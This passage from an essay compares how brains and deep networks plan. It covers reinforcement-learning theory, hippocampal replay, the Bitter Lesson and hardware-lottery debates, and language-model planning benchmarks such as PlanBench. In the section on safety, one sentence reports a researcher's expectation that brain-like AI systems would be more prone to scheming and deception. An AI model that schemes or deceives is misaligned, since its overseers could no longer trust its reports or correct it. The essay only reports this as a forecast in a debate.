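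People seem to mix model-free and model-based learning. In the *two-step task*, a first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. In either place, a second choice may pay out. Suppose you win after an unusual transition. A model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice ended in a win. A learner with a world model switches to the other first choice, because that one usually leads to the place that paid. People's choices show some of each pattern, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review mainly from Princeton by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) linked this to the older definition by finding that people who relied more on model-based learning were less prone to habits.

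The two-step task is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Some researchers argue that a sophisticated model-free learner could make the choices that look model-based, and others that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could make the choices that look model-free. Balleine and Dezfouli add that experimenters often can't be sure what people have understood about the task.

### The successor representation

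Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent plans, because there is a cheaper way to pass it. An agent can store long-run predictions of where it will end up, and leave out how good those places are. This is the *successor representation*:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · I(sₜ = s′)], starting from s₀ = s

I is 1 when the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, so M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to be in s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is then a single weighted sum, V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), where R(s′) is the reward in s′. The agent does not simulate future steps when it chooses.

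Suppose a corridor leading to the lever and chain forks, with the lever in the left-hand room and the chain in the right-hand room. Without discounting, the agent has stored at the fork that going left leads to 0.8 pellets and going right leads to 0.5 drinks of sugar water. When food loses its value, the agent calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 for left and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for right, so it correctly goes right.

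Suppose instead that food keeps its value but the experimenter disconnects the lever, then carries the rat straight into the left-hand room, where it presses the lever and gets nothing. An agent with a successor representation corrects its predictions for that room. But its prediction at the fork is still 0.8 pellets, because it corrects that prediction only by walking from the fork into the room. When it returns to the fork, it goes left. An agent with a world model uses the model to work out that going left now leads to no food, so it goes right.

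Russek and colleagues showed the same thing with simulated mazes. After wandering around a maze, their successor-representation agent took the shortest path to a newly placed reward on its first attempt, which a purely model-free agent could not do. When the researchers blocked the agent's usual path and let it discover the barrier only from the square beside it, the agent still headed towards the barrier from its starting point, whatever its parameter settings. The successor representation adapts to new values but not to new transitions.

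Replay can hide the weakness of stored values. Russek and colleagues point out that with enough replay between trials, stored values can match the results of planning. A system that adapts only after a pause may have been updating its memory during the pause, so a test of whether it plans at the moment of choice needs to account for such updates.

It is still uncertain whether people use the successor representation. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much behavioural and neural evidence suggests they do, but that how they acquire it has remained unknown. The behavioural evidence is that people adjust more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A world model could produce the same pattern if people learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking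 and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulation of this explanation, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

### Search depth and hierarchical planning

An agent that plans with a world model has to decide how many steps to simulate before it stops and estimates how good the resulting situation is. This number is the *search depth*. With K options at each of N steps there are K^N possible sequences, so 3 options over 12 steps make 531,441.

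This gives a continuum between habit and planning. Write Q₀ for the stored estimate and let each further level of depth apply the model-based formula once:

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)

At depth 0 the agent uses stored values alone. The lever-and-chain problem needs depth 1. A chess player who thinks three moves ahead and then judges the position by feel plans to depth 3. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory of this type, called *plan-until-habit*, in which people search forward to some depth and then fall back on habitual values. The theory accounts for the finding that people plan less deeply under time pressure.

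People also save effort by *pruning*, which means dropping a line of thought that looks unpromising. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, participants moved through a network of points where each step won or lost money, and the best route sometimes required a large early loss. Participants mentally explored several branches but tended to drop the unpromising ones. Pruning is usually sensible, but it makes people miss good outcomes that require a bad first step.

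*Hierarchical planning* breaks a long problem into subgoals and plans each part separately. Splitting the 12-step problem into three legs of four steps leaves 3 × 3⁴ = 243 sequences to consider instead of 531,441. The subgoals must be well chosen, because a plan that has to pass through a bad halfway point may miss the best route. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people divide problems in this way. They also describe simulation at different grain sizes, from single steps to larger chunks to the successor representation, which covers the whole future in one step.

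### How a brain might carry out a plan

Suppose you are walking to a bakery when a friend phones and asks you to collect a parcel first. On one influential account, cells in your prefrontal cortex have kept "bakery" active since you left home, despite distracting shop windows. The basal ganglia allow "parcel" to be added to working memory without erasing "bakery". Your hippocampus holds a map of the area and simulates possible routes. Other regions assign values to where the routes lead, and loops between the cortex and basal ganglia help select what you do next. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

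**The role of the prefrontal cortex** in goal-directed behaviour rests on some of the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested the effects of damaging the relevant areas. Balleine reports that rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, or to connected parts of the thalamus or striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia), keep responding as if neither the value of the food nor the effect of the lever had changed. Silencing a different, outer part of the striatum makes heavily trained rats sensitive to such changes again. These opposite effects are hard to explain if the damage merely makes rats worse at everything. Balleine and Dezfouli's caution still applies, since a rat that ignores devaluation after brain damage may have trouble recalling or using what it learned.

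How the cortex holds a goal in mind is less certain. Arakawa's survey cites neuroscientists who think that the side of the prefrontal cortex generates goals and that its inner surface helps choose actions based on current needs. But it also cites the view that the prefrontal cortex directs attention to memories stored elsewhere.

**The gate on working memory** comes from a computer model that Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank published in *Making working memory work* (2006). Earlier theories of mental control often amounted to a "homunculus", a little person in the head who decides what to remember. O'Reilly and Frank replaced it with the learned gate that Leabra also uses. According to LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, the gate can update groups of neurons in the simulated prefrontal cortex separately, so a new goal can enter one group while another keeps the old goal. *Analogous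 computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes a second gate that controls which stored items influence action.

The model shows that such a gate could work, but brain scans only partly support the idea that people have one. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reports basal ganglia activity when people had to keep updating their memory over several trials, but no evidence of activity in the striatum at the moment when the gate should open. An earlier study had found striatal activity at that moment, but no basal ganglia activity during sustained updating. The newer paper also acknowledges that attention might explain its positive result. Even if the gate is real, it doesn't plan, and Arakawa notes that researchers still need to test whether the model can learn planning tasks without extra parts.

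Research on **maps in the hippocampus** goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who found that rats that had explored a maze freely could later use what they had learned to head efficiently for a goal. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses at a junction, these cells fire in sequences that sweep forward along the paths it could take, and Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the sweeps closely match where the rat then goes. Similar sequences, called replay, occur while animals rest. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, find support for replay's role both in decisions and in keeping memories intact.

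Researchers disagree about how much replay is planning. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that when replay just before or after a run concerned the current task, rats made more accurate choices afterwards. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently, which looks more like preserving memories.

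Other results on hippocampal replay fit the planning account poorly. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports on four rats in a maze where some arms gave a shock. Nearly all replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and it didn't favour the safe arms over the dangerous ones. Just before one choice, a rat's cells replayed a run into a shock arm, and the rat then chose the safe arm. This could still be planning, since a planner should imagine bad options and reject them, but the study recorded too few replays at the point of choice to settle the question. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* also presents a model that reproduces known replay findings without assuming that replay serves to improve decisions. So although replay itself is well established, engineers who base planners on it are relying on a contested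 interpretation of what it does.

**How the brain chooses between habit and planning** is also unsettled. A popular theory holds that the two compete and that the brain uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Balleine and Dezfouli say that nobody knows whether the brain has a mechanism for making this choice, and they favour the view that the two cooperate. In one of the experiments they cite, rats learned two actions in strict alternation, so that the reward for one always came just before the other. The researchers stopped all rewards until the rats gave up, then gave them one for free. The rats performed the action that used to follow that reward, not the one that used to earn it. Making the free reward less desirable didn't weaken this effect. In a related experiment, rats responded less vigorously when the researchers devalued the reward that the action itself would earn. Balleine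 and Dezfouli interpret these results to mean that a habit-like association selects a candidate action, and a goal-directed check on its value determines how far the animal goes through with it.

### How far ahead people look

People mostly don't search deeply when they first encounter a problem, which may surprise anyone who thinks that brains plan better than machines. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,000 people a set of 121 two-player board games, nearly all of them new to the players. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different board sizes and rules, and in some, a player who completed a line lost.

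Collins and colleagues compared people with several computer models. The "Intuitive Gamer" looks one move ahead, scores each move by how much it advances its own line or blocks the opponent's, and picks a move with some randomness. The "Expert Gamer" looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions with a more refined formula. A third model moves at random.

In one experiment, 302 people played unfamiliar games once each, making 9,892 moves. The Intuitive Gamer predicted their moves best. On average, it gave people's moves about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer did, and about twice as much as random play. It was the best single model for 259 of the 302 players. Its advantage shrank late in games, when fewer moves were left to consider and models that searched deeper did about as well.

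People's thinking may be "flat", looking only one move ahead at each decision, and still follow an imagined game to its end. Another 238 participants judged how fair a game would be after seeing only its rules and an empty board. The best model of their judgments simulates about six quick games, using one-move lookahead at every turn, and averages the results. It explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgments from game to game, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. The Expert Gamer explained 65%.

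The Expert Gamer and the Intuitive Gamer differ in both depth and scoring formula, so comparing them can't by itself show that depth matters. For the fairness judgments, Collins and colleagues also varied depth and scoring separately, and adding depth alone made the fit worse. The games are a narrow sample. Most adults know tic-tac-toe, and these players could use that knowledge on every board. Collins and colleagues leave open how shallow people's thinking would be in chess, Go or very different games.

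Press coverage went further than the evidence. A Russian news report in July on the study's publication in *Nature* was headlined *Учёные выяснили, как мозг решает незнакомые задачи* ("Scientists have worked out how the brain solves unfamiliar problems"; Darth Sahara, 2026). The study measured choices and judgments, not brain activity. A model that predicts those choices well is good evidence about the method people use, but it provides little evidence about which circuits carry it out.

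People look further ahead with practice. Kuperwajs and colleagues review research on a harder version of tic-tac-toe, in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many to check them all. Researchers fit people's moves with a model that builds a search tree from the most promising moves, prunes the weak ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, as people do. The fits give robust evidence that experts search deeper than novices. Experts also overlook fewer features, so they gain from seeing the board better too.

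Search and pattern recognition are harder to separate in chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how strong and weaker players searched, but strong players were much better at remembering positions. Later researchers found that chess players lose much of this advantage when the pieces are scrambled, which suggests that they store familiar patterns. Yet playing under time pressure or while counting backwards hurts experts more than novices, which would make sense if experts depend on search. One proposal in the review is that players go from novice to expert through deeper search, and from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition.

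Online play now provides far more data. Researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain by thinking harder in each position of 12.5 million games. Players spent longer on positions where thinking helped more, and this tendency was stronger in better players. But according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, no theory yet explains step by step how people plan in chess.

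## The argument that brains have something deep networks lack

People often look only one move ahead in an unfamiliar game, and neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain plans. Backers of brain-inspired AI nevertheless think that brains have something deep networks lack, and that engineers should copy it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Brains plan over long horizons and learn from little data, on about 20 watts.
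2. Deep networks do not match this.
3. The shortfall comes from how deep networks are built, and not from too little scale or training.
4. Neuroscientists understand the responsible mechanisms well enough for engineers to copy them.
5. The copied mechanisms would bring their benefits to machine hardware.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if more scale would remove the shortfall, engineers don't need the brain's mechanisms, and if nobody knows the mechanisms, they can't copy them yet.

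All five premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can measure what brains and present networks do. To find out whether the design of networks causes their failures, they have to change the design while holding scale and training fixed, then change scale and training while holding the design fixed. Assessing how much neuroscientists understand requires a judgement about the state of the science. Whether the benefits would carry over to machines is a forecast that engineers can only settle by building the machines.

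### What a brain does on 20 watts

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, roughly a two-hundredth as much. This comparison doesn't count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind the brain, or the millions of people one trained model can serve. But it still shows that intelligence can run on very little power.

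The claim that people learn from less data also depends on what you count. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) estimate that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his lifetime. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat him in 2016, had learned from 100 million or more. But Lee learned Go with an evolved brain and years of other experience. Lake and colleagues accept this, saying that people never start "from scratch" and that this is the secret of their success. So the claim is true of what people learn within a lifetime, given the brain and experience they bring to it.

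People also carry out plans that take years, such as earning a degree, but they rely on calendars, written notes and other people's deadlines, much as a language model relies on its harness. This ability is therefore better credited to a person with tools and a society than to a brain alone.

Deep networks clearly need more data than people do to learn many skills. The evidence on how well they plan is mixed and has changed quickly. Even if a shortfall were confirmed, its cause would still be unknown.

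### Why the design might be at fault

People who blame the design disagree about what is missing from it.

Lake and colleagues think deep networks lack a set of abilities that children have very early. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and they treat other people as having goals. Older children and adults also build new concepts from parts they already know. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle recognises the wheels, motor and handlebars, and can guess how to ride it.

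Lake and colleagues doubt that training alone will produce these abilities. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose layout researchers have fixed, whereas evolution varied the layout too. They write that building the abilities from scratch in a fixed layout "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". This is an argument against only one way of using deep networks, since they say that deep networks could incorporate the missing ingredients. They think psychology is currently a more reliable guide to those ingredients than neuroscience. Researchers also keep changing the layouts. The transformer, for example, appeared a year after their article.

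One piece of evidence offered for this argument is that people can learn a new handwritten character from a single example. In a test of this ability, people were wrong 4% of the time, and the best convolutional networks were wrong 23% of the time after training on five alphabets. With six times as much training data, the networks' error rate fell to two or three times the human rate. A program that represents each character as a series of pen strokes matched people after training on only five alphabets. So more data closed much of the gap without a change of design, and built-in structure closed it with far less data. This supports the claim that built-in structure makes learning more efficient, but gives little support to the claim that networks can't match people.

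Zador and colleagues think deep networks lack skill at moving through and acting on the physical world. Animals have been evolving this skill for over 500 million years, while abstract thought is recent, so they expect matching animals to be most of the work of building general intelligence. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam the way real beavers do. But language models learned to match or outperform humans on many language tasks from text alone, as *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) acknowledges, so a machine apparently doesn't need an animal's skills first to become good with language. Zador and colleagues could answer that the text came from people who had bodies, and that models trained on it still lack physical common sense.

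The link between design and failure is more direct in lifelong learning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes language models as having only two time scales, a long, expensive training period and then fast use, during which the weights do not change. Further training on new material tends to damage what the models already know, because the same weights serve many skills and an update that reduces the error on new material also alters old skills. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, predicts that the first human-like AI systems will arrive by the mid-2030s and "will not be LLMs" (large language models).

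The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more technical argument about GPT-3. Transformers pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and GPT-3 has 96 layers however hard the problem is. If it takes 30 layers to work out an unfamiliar idea from the text, only 66 are left for building on that idea. Inventing a new device might take hundreds of insights, many of which depend on earlier ones. Byrnes concluded that a network has to store new ideas in its weights before it can build far on them, and that training needs too many examples to do this well. He thinks the brain instead searches through possible explanations of what it perceives until one fits, and can search for longer when a problem is hard.

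A common reply is that a model can write down an intermediate result and then read it back. Each new word brings another pass through all the layers, so total computation grows with the length of the text. Byrnes answered that the model would have to spend layers working out the written idea again each time. This does use up layers, but a transformer processes all its notes in parallel, so the number of layers used need not grow in step with the number of ideas. The limit applies most clearly when a model answers without writing out any working. Byrnes made the argument with very low confidence and later warned readers not to assume that it still reflected Byrnes's views.

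Byrnes still expects that language models will never found and run a large company without human help. Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI, closer to the cortex, will do so, and that it might need no more computing power than a single gaming graphics card, even for training. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. So the estimate can only be right if what a brain knows can be stored in far less than one byte per synapse.

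Among those who hold this view, Astera has committed the most money, over $1 billion. In a February 2026 statement, McCaleb named two sets of deficits. The first is missing abilities, including long-range planning, continuous learning, learning from a handful of examples, and coping with situations unlike those in training. The second is safety. Nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values in circumstances that training didn't cover, or how to reliably explain why a model makes a decision.

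The safety problems of deep networks are a weaker reason to turn to the brain than their missing abilities. McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but human brains are also hard to interpret, and people's goals change with circumstances. Byrnes agrees with McCaleb that brain-like designs are powerful, but expects them to make alignment much harder and to produce systems more prone to scheming and deception.

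### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against blaming the design is *The Bitter Lesson*, by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which satisfies them and helps at first. Later it holds the program back, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes it. This keeps happening because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

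Sutton gives four examples. Many chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Researchers in computer vision hand-coded ways to find edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with deep networks.

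Sutton's advice conflicts directly with one version of the argument for brains. Lake and colleagues want machines to begin with, or quickly acquire, something like an infant's grasp of objects and other minds. Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build only general methods that can discover such things. The dispute is partly about the starting point, since Lake and colleagues would also accept a system that learned this knowledge from many earlier tasks instead of having it built in by hand, as long as it ended up with the right kind of representation.

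The lesson counts much less against copying how the brain learns. Sutton wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and a learning rule taken from the brain could be as general as gradient descent. In his vision example, one of the few built-in ideas he says modern networks kept is convolution, which goes back to research on the visual cortex. The lesson also isn't specific to deep networks, since the 1997 chess program depended mostly on search, with little learning.

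Sutton claims that the winning method will be a general one that uses a lot of computation. Byrnes also points out that this doesn't mean every general method will win if it gets enough computation. A plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer is completely general, yet nobody has scaled one up into a good chatbot, so the change of design to the transformer mattered.

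Sutton's lesson also generalises from past cases that he chose. It depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper and on networks continuing to make good use of it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, questioned both, noting that one family of image-recognition networks had nearly doubled in size, from 21.8 to 41.1 million weights, while its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, to about 80%. Much larger networks trained on far more images have since passed 90% on the same test, which fits Sutton's pattern better than it fits Hooker's worry.

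### The hardware lottery and the concentration of money

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, raised a more general objection to Sutton's way of reading history. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. If this happens often, past winners are poor evidence about which ideas are best.

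Deep networks are Hooker's main example. Their main ingredients, including backpropagation and convolutional layers, existed by 1989, but most researchers took decades to accept them. Training a deep network mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this because they do only a few operations at a time and lose time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

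The main programming languages of rule-based AI, LISP and Prolog, handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helps explain why most AI researchers favoured symbolic methods from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. The tradition that produced Soar may therefore have been lucky in the tools available to it, as deep networks later were.

Hooker worries that chipmakers now design hardware around deep networks, which makes it more expensive to try anything else. Hooker describes two researchers who studied capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how parts form wholes. The design ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for deep learning. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the transformer and suggests that text diffusion may also have been held back. A text diffusion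 model drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it, instead of writing one word after another. Text diffusion has nothing to do with the brain. The hardware lottery may therefore have hurt many kinds of ideas, and it gives no special reason to prefer brain-inspired ones.

The hardware lottery also makes a convenient excuse, because supporters of any failed idea can say that it needed a different chip. Researchers can check this by testing for benefits that don't depend on speed. A design that learns from a tenth as many examples will do so on any chip, even if each example takes longer, so a small problem is enough to test it. Convolutional networks passed this kind of test long before graphics chips became popular, reading handwritten digits with an error rate below 1% by 1998. A brain-inspired design that uses data more efficiently should also be able to show that advantage at small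 scale, though showing an advantage in energy may well require new hardware.

McCaleb's complaint that companies put most of their money into transformers weakens the argument against brain-inspired AI that somebody would already have found a better design if one existed. Byrnes also rejects that argument, pointing out that inventors took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases.

Brain-inspired architectures have lacked funding, so the shortage of strong rivals to the transformer is weak evidence against them. But that lack of funding doesn't show that the transformer's design limits it.

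### Two readings of the same cortex

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), posted on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell used neuroscience to argue that the brain's design is less special than it looks. Cannell described the brain as a simple starting layout plus a general learning method that acquires nearly everything else from experience.

The best evidence that one part of the cortex can learn to do another's job comes from ferrets. Researchers redirected the nerves from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed cells that respond to edges, as the visual cortex does, and the animals could see with it, though not as well as usual. Similarly, blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes process the echoes partly in areas that usually handle vision.

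The genome is too small to specify each synapse individually. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters and can hold about 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome only described the brain, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses, so most of the detail must come from growth rules and learning.

Cannell concluded that what a learning system becomes depends mainly on its data. Deep networks, like brains, begin with a little structure and learn the rest, so Cannell expected them to approach general intelligence as they approached the size of a brain.

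A reader objected that specialised areas appear in much the same places in nearly everyone, that damage to one area can cause a specific and lasting disability, and that some mammals behave in complex ways straight after birth. Cannell replied that damaging a part of the brain destroys whatever it has learned, and that small, short-lived animals rely more on inborn behaviour because they have less time to learn. That is a fair answer for the cortex, but Cannell's account gives separate jobs to older structures, with the basal ganglia routing information between areas of cortex and the amygdala helping to assign value. Cannell also expected successful AI to have a design very similar to the brain's. So Cannell's view is evidence against building in a lot of specific knowledge, but it is compatible with copying the brain's overall design.

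Like Cannell, Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning method, and cites the small genome as a reason. But Cannell thought deep networks already do something similar, partly because some networks that learn from images develop features like those in the visual cortex. Byrnes thinks the cortex's method is different and that nobody has found it yet. So the facts they both accept about the cortex can't show that the design of deep networks is at fault.

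Scaling experiments could help settle this. Researchers can train two designs at several sizes on the same data and compare how performance changes with size. If the gap between them shrinks as both grow, lack of scale explains much of the gap at small sizes. If one levels off while the other keeps improving, its design is limiting it. Several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV and Mamba, have roughly matched it without clearly overtaking it. This may mean that data and computing power limit all of them, or that they share a flaw, since all are deep networks that learn by gradient descent.

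### How much neuroscientists know

Someone who blames the design of deep networks still needs to know what to copy from the brain. The human cortex consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, most with about six layers of cells. According to Byrnes, there are dozens of contradictory theories of what each layer does. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would run as a program that could see, talk and reason, whereas the existing simulations are toys. Byrnes therefore agrees that the design of deep networks is the problem but thinks nobody can copy the solution yet. Byrnes hopes researchers keep failing until there is a plan for making the result safe.

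Lake and colleagues warn that even widely accepted ideas about the brain are shaky. Textbooks often explain learning by the strengthening of a connection between two neurons that fire at nearly the same time. But the neurons must fire much closer together in time than the events that animals learn to connect, and the strengthening fades within days, while learned behaviour can last for months. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain couldn't work by backpropagation, but engineers used it anyway. If they had insisted on biological plausibility, they would have given up their most useful tool, which trains today's networks.

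Supporters of the brain-inspired approach often admit that they don't yet know what to copy. Zador and colleagues say that the greatest challenge is to identify which details of the brain's circuits and chemistry matter for AI and which to ignore. They believe that the brain solves credit assignment over time very efficiently, by a mechanism still to be discovered. Astera lists among its research problems how higher-level planning arises and which structures support reasoning about what might have happened, so it doesn't yet have those mechanisms to copy either. Its plan makes sense as a bet that neuroscientists will find some of the answers within ten years, which is why it funds neuroscience and AI research side by side.

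However, engineers don't need a complete theory. Convolutional networks came from two facts about the visual cortex, at a time when most of its workings were unknown. Those facts took decades to come into wide use in AI. Zador and colleagues suggest this was partly because too few people knew both neuroscience and AI, while Hooker attributes it to a lack of suitable chips. The difference matters in practice, because training more researchers in both fields would not have sped up the processors of the 1990s.

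### Whether the benefits would carry over to machines

The brain saves energy partly because its neurons fire rarely. A neuron uses far more energy when it fires than when it doesn't, and according to Zador and colleagues, typical neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Making most of a network's units inactive may save nothing on an ordinary graphics chip. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units feeds another layer of 1,000, and only 1% of the first layer is active. Only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of the multiplications matter, because the rest are by zero, but a chip that multiplies the whole table of weights still does all 1,000,000.

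A chip that skips the zeros could achieve this saving. Zador and colleagues report that some recent hardware that computes with pulses is orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient. Today's machines also use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and processor, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* recommends chips that store and compute in the same place, as synapses do. But in the same report, the computer scientist Cornelia Fermüller notes that brain-like hardware has so far been limited to fairly low-level tasks. Hooker estimated that designing a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and that a factory costs about $7 billion. Astera could pay for several designs but would need to use someone else's factory.

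Some of the brain's features may also solve problems that computers don't have, so engineers wouldn't need to copy them all. Zador and colleagues mention that as few as one in ten messages may get across a synapse, and that even very active neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second. The brain needs ways to cope with such slow and unreliable parts, but a computer doesn't. Computers can also copy a network's weights exactly, so one machine can pass what it learns to a million others.

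Aircraft are the usual comparison, since they fly without flapping their wings. Lake and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which says that the Wright brothers and others succeeded when they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. This is a good reason not to copy the brain's surface features, but the quotation leaves out what the Wrights learned from birds. Wilbur Wright had watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to regain their balance, and the brothers used the same principle to steer their aircraft, building wings that twisted but did not flap.

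The comparison with flight most weakens the case for the brain-inspired approach because nobody has a theory of intelligence that engineers could use to work out which features of the brain matter. The Wrights could test a wing shape in a wind tunnel and measure its lift, so they knew which features of a bird mattered for flight. Until there is such a theory for intelligence, engineers can only find out by building a feature into a machine and checking what happens when they remove it.

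### What the existence of brains proves

Astera calls the brain "living proof" of a more efficient path to intelligence. Brains do prove that general intelligence is physically possible and can run on 20 watts.

Brains show that intelligence is possible, but they don't prove that a machine needs the brain's design. Feather and colleagues, who want AI researchers to compare their models with brains, say only that the brain is the one "universally agreed-upon example" of intelligence, and accept that it may not be the upper limit. *NeuroAI and Beyond* goes further, noting that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body and hypothesising that general intelligence requires one. But every agreed example also has living cells and eats food, and few people think a machine needs those. To show that a body is necessary, researchers would need to explain what it provides that nothing else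 could, and show that systems without that ingredient keep failing.

Animals offer some evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular brain layout. Crows solve difficult problems without the six-layered cortex that mammals have. Octopuses, whose last common ancestor with people was probably a simple worm-like animal, have most of their neurons in their arms and still learn to open jars. A defender of brain-inspired architectures can reply that these brains may run similar algorithms on different circuits. If so, the algorithm is the thing to copy, and one that works in both a crow and a person might also emerge in a deep network that nobody modelled on either.

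## Whether deep networks can plan

Planning is the ability that backers of brain-inspired AI most often say deep networks lack, and until 2024 most tests supported that claim. Scores have since risen so far that much of the dispute is now about whether the trained network or the software around it does the planning.

### Tests that stated the rules

PlanBench, which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University introduced in 2022, tests language models on problems from automated planning, a branch of AI whose conventional programs solve them easily. In its best-known set, Blocksworld, the model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, lifting one block at a time. The prompt states every rule, and a program checks the list. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The group also gave 50 people one such problem each,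 and 39 solved theirs.

Kambhampati's group then changed the words but kept the rules. For example, "pick up" became "attack". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it works only from the rules. No language model of the time solved even 5% of the disguised problems. This suggested that the models had relied on the many texts about stacking blocks in their training data.

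Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer, did much better. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. Planning researchers tested GPT-5 on a harder collection in late 2025, and it solved about as many problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than for earlier models.

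CogEval, a 2023 study by Momennejad and colleagues, adapted experiments on people's mental maps for eight language models. A prompt might describe some rooms, the doors between them and the location of a reward, then ask for the best route. Some prompts then moved the reward or changed the connections, much as Russek and colleagues did in their simulated mazes. The models handled some simple layouts, but in others they gave routes that used doors that didn't exist or went in circles. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that planning had not emerged in these models, perhaps because they had no map of the rooms to plan with.

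Apple researchers made the best-known case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so 7 discs take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

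Critics soon found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that Apple had counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. Listing the 32,767 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs also takes more text than the models could output in one answer. Alex Lawsen, who wrote the most widely shared reply with an AI model as co-author, instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, and several models supplied one. He later called the reply a joke that contained mistakes. The output limit doesn't explain failures at eight discs, which take only 255 moves, and a Spanish team that repeated the experiment found that models still had trouble there.

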